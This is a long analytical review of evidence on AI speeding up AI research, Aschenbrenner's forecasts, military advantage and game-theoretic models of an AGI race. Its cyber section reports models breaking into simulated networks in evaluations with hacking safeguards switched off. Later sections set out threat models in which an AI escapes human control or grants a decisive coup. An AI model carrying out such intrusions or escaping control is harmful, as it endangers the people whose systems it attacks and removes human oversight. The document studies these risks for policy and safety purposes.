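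That trial is now mostly of historical interest because it tested the tools of early 2025, and AI has improved greatly since. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers needed 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%.

METR thinks these figures are too low because the study missed the people and tasks that gained most from AI. A growing share of programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also deterred some. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

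In November 2026, METR tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning script, which gives a trained model extra training, run as fast as possible. They randomly assigned each person to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This compares a newer model with an older one, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But the task had a fixed goal and a clear score, which much research lacks.

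### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Code is easy for companies to count, and Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much of it per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, worked out what this could mean for research.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This figure barely changes if coding and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. It drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code. It could drop further, to about 2, if AI writes nearly twice as many lines as a person to do the same job. People also now write code they would not have written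 by hand, such as a web page for monitoring their AI agents. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone had made researchers at Anthropic about 2.5 times as productive, and that the gain was larger if AI also helped with their other work.

The pace of research rises by less than researchers' output because it also depends on chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research grows with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55. By this rule, the 2.8-fold increase in output estimated from eight times as much code speeds up research 1.8-fold. Adjusting for wordy or useless code would lower this estimate.

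Counts of completed tasks have similar problems. OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of labor for every human workday in its research organization. The company also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures.

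In its November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of jobs that involved writing code for running models.

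If tasks of this length fill half of a researcher's week and AI does 46% of them instantly, the researcher saves 23% of the week and works 1.3 times as fast. The true speedup could be lower, since people have to check the results and clean up after failures. It could also be higher, because agents help with longer tasks and with some that they can't finish alone. The 46% also depends on which tasks researchers hand over. If they give agents harder work, the success rate can fall while the benefit grows.

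Researchers' own estimates of the benefit aren't much help either. In an Anthropic survey in March 2026, the median answer was that AI had raised output fourfold. METR (2026), in a May review of the company's safety case, found such surveys weak evidence because they had small samples and leading framing. It also noted that people are bad at judging their own speed, as the programmers in 2025 had been.

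### Measuring a whole lab

METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids these conversions by looking at the models directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

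The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Overall, METR estimated a doubling but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

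Unreleased models affected this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the change to a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, rather than to lasting acceleration. The internal models are hard to reconcile with that explanation.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speedup over the next year. Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI. The company said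 it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors.

With the redactions, the public evidence is fairly thin, consisting of one company's index and a range that starts barely above no change. But METR's staff saw much more and still estimated a doubling, and they had no obvious motive to exaggerate. Anthropic's own figures also suggest a speedup near that size. In a public document in August, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for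 automated research.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speedup in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

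Less than two months later, in an interview that The News International reported on November 29, senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The lab had released several stronger models in between, so both statements could be true. But the October report is better evidence for the period it covers, because it was supported by an index and the interview included no figures. The contrast with Anthropic also suggests that the speedup depends on how a lab works and which models its researchers use, not just on whether AI can write code.

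Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates had usually been too high. This supports the case for a software explosion because it shows how far a lab can get without ever larger training runs. However, Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Labs might need fewer chips to train each model but still need a great many for the research that makes training more efficient.

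### Against Aschenbrenner's timetable

In Aschenbrenner's slower timetable, AI systems working as engineers in 2026/27 have blind spots but make algorithmic progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast. OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25% on different kinds of work show that such blind spots exist.

METR measured progress from chips and algorithms together, so comparing the pace requires separating them. In Aschenbrenner's accounting, each contributes half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. If the index rises in step with effective compute, Anthropic's 1.9-fold pace means 1.9 OOMs a year instead of one. Removing the fifth of the acceleration that METR doesn't attribute to AI leaves about 1.7 OOMs. Chips still provide half an OOM, so algorithms must provide 1.2, or 2.4 times their old rate, which would put Anthropic ahead of schedule. If algorithms supplied four fifths of past growth, which is closer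 to Kaplan's account, they would need to improve only 1.9 times as fast. Across all developers, METR found a 1.4-fold pace, which in Aschenbrenner's accounting means algorithms improving about 1.6 times as fast as before.

His forecast for this stage therefore looks about right for Anthropic, and too fast for Google DeepMind as of October. Many people expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. Still, being right about this stage is little evidence that he is right about the last one. AI can double the pace of research by doing much of the work while people do the rest, but a tenfold speedup needs almost complete automation, and would then also depend on *r* and on chips.

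### Kannegieter's objections two years later

Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) is the most detailed early critique of the 2027 forecast. It identifies four "leaps of faith" in *Situational Awareness*: that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high-school student, that language models can reason, that training data would not run out, and that researchers would solve hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

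Later results contradict Kannegieter's unqualified claim that language models "can't reason". The evidence for it included GPT-4 getting fewer than 10% of five-digit arithmetic problems right and the best model scoring 43% on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which people averaged 84%. Five months later, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC, at great expense. By 2026, AI had also solved problems whose answers were not in its training data. Genewein and colleagues recount that it had constructed a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, translated a program of 500,000 lines into another language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

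The worry about a shortage of training data has also weakened. Kannegieter cited an estimate that high-quality public text could run out by about 2028, and doubted that AI-written text could replace it. Labs have since increasingly trained models by having them practice on problems and learn from the results. Genewein and colleagues think this may get around the shortage fairly smoothly. This training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Kannegieter's point that much expertise was never written down still holds for research judgment, the ability to tell which ideas deserve more computing power.

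The objection about reliability has held up better than the one about reasoning. Kannegieter argued that an AI researcher that made things up even occasionally would build later work on its own errors. Agents at OpenAI still need frequent correction on longer tasks. But "mostly reliable" agents have proved useful, because people and automatic tests catch many of their mistakes, and a failed experiment does far less harm than a crashed car. The comparison with a high-school student was always loose. Kannegieter was right that models are much better than people at some things and much worse at others, and OpenAI makes the same point in the subtitle of its November post.

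Kannegieter also contrasted the 2027 forecast with surveys of AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance of automating work like their own by around 2060. That date now looks far too late. Kannegieter acknowledged that labs might have unpublished breakthroughs but doubted it, citing an OpenAI executive who said the company's internal models were not far ahead of its free ones. METR's findings at Anthropic depend partly on such unreleased models.

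### What forecasters expect

The forecasters who responded most strongly to METR's report focused on how much faster it implies researchers are working. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates this from the reported doubling in the pace of AI progress. If the overall pace doubles while chips grow as before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as they were. If experiments and labor matter equally, labor must have sped up by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra settles on a labor speedup of roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

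Cotra then extends the trend with a "naive extrapolation" in which faster researchers build better AI, which speeds them up again, and superintelligence arrives within a year. But by Cotra's own square rule, a tenfold pace of algorithmic progress would require labor to speed up at least a hundredfold, ten times today's speedup. That may well be possible with millions of AI researchers, but the rule that makes the current speedup of labor look so large also implies that each further gain in pace requires much more labor. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling the pace requires researchers to be only 3.5 times as fast, and a tenfold pace requires them to be about 66 times as fast.

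Others extrapolate to slightly later dates. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who projects from Anthropic's internal data that Claude models will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could almost fully automate it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel shortened that forecast, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mathematics may be an easier case than AI research, though, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks on thousands of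 chips.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who took part in a debate that Patel published later that month as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, expects a much longer wait. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. A 20% chance is still high for an event of that size, but it is far below the near-certainty that some advocates of a government project assume.

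The short and long forecasts should start to predict clearly different results fairly soon. If the feedback loop compounds as Cotra's extrapolation assumes, Anthropic's pace should be well above double by late 2027, even if its chip supply grows no faster than before. If the pace stays near double while AI does more and more of the work, it is probably limited by chips or by new ideas getting harder to find.

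## Evidence on whether faster research brings decisive military advantage

Faster AI research gives a country military power only once it turns the results into weapons or operations that work. For most kinds of weapon, doing that quickly requires a century of progress across all technology to happen in less than a decade. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence could move fast enough to dominate any rival. The evidence supports this claim much better for hacking than for tanks, aircraft or nuclear forces.

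### The Gulf War comparison

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and ample time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, better tank sights and early stealth aircraft.

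He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. A two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress if military technology advanced ten times as fast as before, but only six years if it advanced three times as fast. Six years is far less than the coalition's lead, and a one-year lead would fall short of it even at the tenfold pace.

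In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the coalition's technology was so deadly in the Gulf War because Iraqi units made serious mistakes, such as digging poor positions, and that it would have achieved much less against a skilled defender. US Marines with much older tanks also suffered very few losses. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* applies similar reasoning to AGI. When defenders spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time, an AGI might find the easiest way through, but "the cheapest route would still be far from free". This is a good argument against expecting an AGI to win through brilliant generalship, but a weaker one against expecting it to win by inventing weapons for which the defenders have not prepared.

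Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead of months might be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid. He reasons that even before wide deployment, the first superintelligences might shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking, direct small drone swarms at its leaders or design new biological weapons. Hacking needs little besides computers, but drones and biological weapons require physical production. His claim about months therefore depends mainly on the first compression and on cyber operations.

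The United States would also need to have such a lead. Aschenbrenner expects American algorithms to provide a tenfold to hundredfold advantage if nobody steals them, which equals two to four years of algorithmic progress at the pace before AI speeds up research. But he thinks China could make up part of the difference by building more computing capacity. He estimates that Huawei's AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and he notes that China added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

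### Invention and adoption

Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation considers both a sudden breakthrough and a slower shift in power in his March 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Mitre, 2025). The testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, draws on a paper of the same name that he wrote with Joel Predd. The sudden breakthrough would be a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind. In the slower case, many armed forces adopt AGI, which changes the balance between hiding and finding, between the precision of weapons and their number, or between central and local command. The countries that adapt best gain the most.

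Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz to support the view that adopting a military technology has usually mattered more than inventing it. Britain, for example, pioneered aircraft carriers, but the United States and Japan had built the strongest carrier forces by the Second World War.

Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late nineteenth century, Germany made many of the major discoveries in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to how widely American firms spread machine tools and new manufacturing methods, helped by a large supply of ordinary engineers. Ding and Allan Dafoe have also studied the military effects of electricity, which were broad, delayed and dependent on civilian industry. An OpenAI paper on international security likewise concludes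 that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often influenced the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

If adoption takes years, a few months' lead in invention may be worth little. Suppose one country invents a technology six months before its rival but takes five years to adopt it across its armed forces. If the rival takes four years, it will finish six months before the first country.

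The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to expect delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between better AI methods, products that use them, and adoption by people and organizations. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations have to change how they work. Electrification was slow partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so applying their conclusion to war requires a further argument.

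Military adoption of AI might be faster for two reasons. A government that fears defeat can override many of the rules and habits that slow civilian adoption. AI might also do much of the work of adoption itself, by rewriting software, planning new factories and training staff, whereas electricity and the other technologies in Ding's cases could spread only as people learned to use them.

Armed forces can be slow to use technology they already have. In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, the former Navy secretary criticizes the Pentagon's rigid structure for giving too little weight to AI and cyber operations. He considers it a strategic error to rely on a future "messianic" AGI instead of the uneven breakthroughs already available. Even if a government-led project built AGI first, the military might not be ready to use it.

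### Building and testing new weapons

Much of a new weapon's cost can lie outside research. More than four fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced uranium and plutonium. About 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. An AI that designed the bomb overnight would have spared physicists a great deal of work, but the country would still have needed the plants. Most of the possible savings lay in producing the material, and AI might also have found a cheaper way to do that.

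Modern weapons take a long time to reach the armed forces. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. If design and analysis took up half of a 14-year program like this, and AI made them ten times as fast without speeding up testing and construction, the program would still take 7.7 years. That is less than twice as fast. To fit a century of military progress into a decade, testing and construction would have to speed up almost as much as design and analysis.

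Simulation can replace some tests. For three decades after 1992, the United States maintained its nuclear weapons without explosive testing, partly by simulating them on supercomputers. But its scientists could check those simulations against data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. The designers of a completely new kind of weapon would have to collect such data first.

Aschenbrenner expects self-multiplying robot factories to solve the manufacturing problem by creating an industrial boom. If output grew 30% a year, it would increase almost 14-fold in a decade but only 1.7-fold in two years. A two-year lead would therefore give a country somewhat more industry than its rival, but far too little to build the billions of drones he imagines, unless growth were much faster or the country concentrated its industry on weapons.

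Wartime governments have expanded military production quickly before. American factories produced about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, roughly doubling output every year, by converting an enormous car industry and hiring millions of people. China now has a larger manufacturing base than the United States, so a contest in converting factories might favor China even if American AI were better.

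Germany's "wonder weapons" of the Second World War are often cited as a warning against relying on invention. An article from the Marine Corps Association uses them, including the Me 262 jet fighter, as an example of seeking a technological way to win a war. By 1943 the Allies had more equipment and people and had learned from their early defeats, and the jets did not change the outcome. However, Germany had only a short lead in jets and was already losing when they arrived, so this case is weak evidence about a country that is 20 years ahead in many technologies at once.

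New software for existing weapons could spread much faster than new aircraft. Ukraine built well over a million drones in 2024, and a country with a fleet of that size could install a better navigation or targeting program in days. A lead of a few months in AI might then matter on the battlefield even if the country built no new factories. But it would need to have built the drones already, and the enemy would start looking for countermeasures as soon as it encountered the new software.

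### Cyber operations

Hacking doesn't require manufacturing, and AI has recently become much better at it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps.

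By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder cyber range in every completed run. This network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

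These results are the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim about months. On this test, a country with GPT-6 Astra would have had an attacker that always succeeded, while a rival using GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed every time. Cyber capability has also grown quickly over a longer period. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is nearly sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Newer models have since exceeded the faster trend.

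The tests leave out much of what an attacker would face in a war. According to Thesis9, nobody was defending the simulated network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version, so the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do, but a government running its own model could switch them off too. The lack of defenders matters more, because in a real attack one alarm might lead defenders to disconnect a system or change its passwords. Earlier in the year, AISI noted that its ranges lacked both active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

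Other tests used real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI for security risks, found that the model solved 39% of its "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A military's most important systems are probably closer to that category than to an office network. Some have no connection to the internet, and others run on unusual equipment that an attacker can't easily study in advance. Disabling a whole military would also require breaking into many such systems and keeping them out of action long enough for the attacker's forces to take advantage.

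A lead in hacking may also be short-lived, because anyone can download and run open-weight models. AISI found that two recent ones from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The institute cautioned that open models might take longer to match closed models' most recent jumps in capability.

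Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results by saying that organizations must reassess their resilience now. How much the repairs protect organizations will depend on how quickly they install them.

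### Nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner believes a lead of a couple of years would let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones might sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

An attack on nuclear forces has to meet a far higher standard than the coalition did in Iraq, where it lost 31 tanks and still won overwhelmingly. If a rival has 12 submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 12 is only 54%. One surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

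Missile defense faces the same problem. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders stopped 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. More than half were slow drones, and none carried a nuclear warhead. At the same success rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through.

The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent, so its leaders would have to trust a superintelligence's prediction that the first attempt would work. The rival could meanwhile build more warheads, hide them better or prepare to launch at the first sign of an attack. Aschenbrenner's claim that a decisive advantage requires no "godlike" advances is plausible for a war like the one in Iraq, but disarming a nuclear power without suffering retaliation would require a nearly godlike advance. He also mentions wholly new science, such as a way to deactivate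 nuclear weapons remotely. Nobody can rule that out, but there is no evidence for estimating how likely it is or how long it would take.

Fear of such an attack could cause a war even if the attack would fail. Mitre warns that what countries believe about AGI and its first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology itself. A government that expected to lose its deterrent within a year might act before then. Aschenbrenner agrees that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", at least initially.

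### Planning for more than one outcome

Mitre calls the pace of progress toward AGI uncertain but considers AGI plausible enough, and its consequences large enough, that the government should plan for it. He doesn't recommend betting on a wonder weapon. He lists five potential problems: wonder weapons, slower shifts in power, nonexperts using AI to build dangerous weapons, an AI system escaping human control, and instability caused by the race itself. He asked the Senate subcommittee to judge the next National Defense Strategy by how well it handles all five.

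In a talk summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre stressed that a policy that helps with one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a secret crash program might improve the chance of getting a wonder weapon first, but it could also frighten rivals and keep the technology away from the ordinary units that would need years to learn to use it.

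Later RAND work also treats national competition in AI as more than one race. RAND (2026) compares it to a pentathlon, in which reaching AGI, using AI for military power and adopting it across the economy are separate events. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests planning for many steps that add up rather than a single dangerous moment. This approach would give governments more chances to correct mistakes, but it assumes that no single step is large enough to decide the contest.

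In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The country would make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter adversaries' new military uses of AI. This strategy is better suited to a world in which a country that falls behind has time to catch up, as it would if nuclear deterrence holds and most new weapons take years to build. Resilience might not be enough if Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead could neutralize nuclear weapons.

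## Strategic models of a national project and its rivals

China would probably react to an American AGI project, and its reaction could decide whether the project made the United States safer. It might speed up its own work, agree to stop, steal the technology or attack the data centers. Game-theoretic models can show which of these would make sense under stated assumptions. The models need numbers that nobody has measured, such as how much worse it would be to lose control of an AI than to lose the race. They are therefore better at showing which beliefs matter than at predicting what governments will do.

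### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, the starting point for much later work, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

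A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and, if a rival succeeds, 1 minus its enmity toward that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. These effects balance when safety equals µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams. If µ and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five teams each choose 0.2. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by reducing safety.

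| Risk of disaster (µ = 1, enmity = 1) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows anyone's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Every team knows everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

Knowing every team's capability makes the race more dangerous because the leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows. If its capability is 0.3 above the runner-up's, it can choose a safety level of up to 0.3. Any more caution would give the runner-up a reason to reduce its own safety and overtake it. With two teams of random capability, the lead averages a third, so the average safety level is also a third. With five teams, both averages fall to a sixth.

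The results depend heavily on how much a team gains by taking risks. If µ were 2, so that skill counted for twice as much, two hostile teams that knew nothing about each other's capabilities would take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much to change how far risk-taking pays off, since it depends on the technology, but they suggest steering research toward methods that reward it less. They also point out that hiding progress from rivals can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

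The model omits much that matters for a national project, such as teams' ability to negotiate, sabotage one another or drop out. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, an attitude that makes racing look reasonable.

### Why a race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that make racing attractive also imply three dangers: war, loss of control, and the concentration of power at home. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and act mainly to survive.

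If superintelligence could neutralize China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong reason to attack an American project before it finished. It might choose a limited strike on data centers or chip factories, or a cyberattack, in the hope that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the project to avoid this risk, and each one undermines the case for racing:

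- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race.
- The project might stay secret, but its construction sites, energy use and staff would be hard to hide.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Better protection against spies does not solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if it can't keep up by stealing the research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

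According to the loss-of-control argument, the rapid progress that the project's case depends on would also make its AI systems harder to control. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, since rivals could otherwise keep up. But rapid progress leaves little time to invent new ways of controlling each system, and methods that work on one system may fail on another that is thousands of times more capable. By assumption, the system that provided the decisive advantage would also be stronger than any army that might try to stop it.

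The last danger remains even if the project succeeds and its AI obeys. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat China's armed forces would also have an overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the American government, and could use it to end the democracy the project was meant to defend. A project built quickly and in secret would leave little time to design safeguards against such a coup.

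Some of these conclusions follow more surely than others. Power over other countries' armies clearly implies power at home. Rapid progress makes loss of control more likely than slow progress would, but the risk could still be small if controlling AI is easy, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that. China would go to war only if it believed in the decisive advantage strongly enough to risk nuclear retaliation. The weaker that belief, the less reason China has to attack and the less reason the United States has to race. The argument is therefore strongest against Aschenbrenner, who expects a decisive advantage, and has little force against the Special Competitive Studies Project's case for leading in a general-purpose technology.

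### When one side doubts the other

Advocates of racing usually treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman consider it a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other is racing. They illustrate this with the payoffs below, arranged here to match their description.

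| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 for each | 0 for the US, 2 for China |
| **United States races** | 2 for the US, 0 for China | 1 for each |

Suppose the United States thinks there is a probability *p* that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. With these payoffs, holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%, so it can be the better choice even if the United States thinks China will probably race.

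But it depends largely on winning alone being worth only 2. If winning alone were worth 8, the United States would need to be at least 33% confident that China would hold back to justify holding back itself. At 9.5 it would need to be 67% confident, and above 10 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which no level of confidence would justify holding back.

An example in the same paper leads to a much stricter requirement. In it, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If only survival counts, the United States should build, and should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China won't build. Whether the right threshold is closer to 11% or 90% depends on how much better mutual restraint is than victory. A president who regards a safe victory as nearly as good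 as mutual restraint will need strong evidence that China will hold back.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, specify when each kind of game applies. In their RAND model, two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects precautions. Exactly one gets AGI first. The winner receives *A*, the loser receives *B*, and *c* is subtracted from both payoffs if either country chose the faster pace. A country that keeps to the normal pace against a faster rival wins with probability *x*, below one half.

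Choosing the faster pace raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, both countries can hold back, and neither would benefit from speeding up alone. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a slower country wins 30% of the time. The gain from speeding up is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. If *c* is 10, both countries race.

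At a cost of 40, both countries can hold back if each thinks the other is at least 40% likely to do so. At a cost of 20, the figure is 80%, because the payoffs imply that the required confidence is the gain divided by the cost. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will need ways to verify each other's restraint. They also extend the model to many rounds, where cooperation is easier if AGI seems far off and ordinary AI progress already brings large benefits. The premise of rapid acceleration works against cooperation, because a country that expects AGI within a year has few future rounds to lose. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

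In the RAND model, a country that expects its rival to speed up always speeds up too, because one country's recklessness already causes the full harm and the other's caution doesn't reduce it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the danger depend on how careful the winner was. In its model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A country might then do better to be careful even while its rival races, because it could still win and would then avoid the catastrophe.

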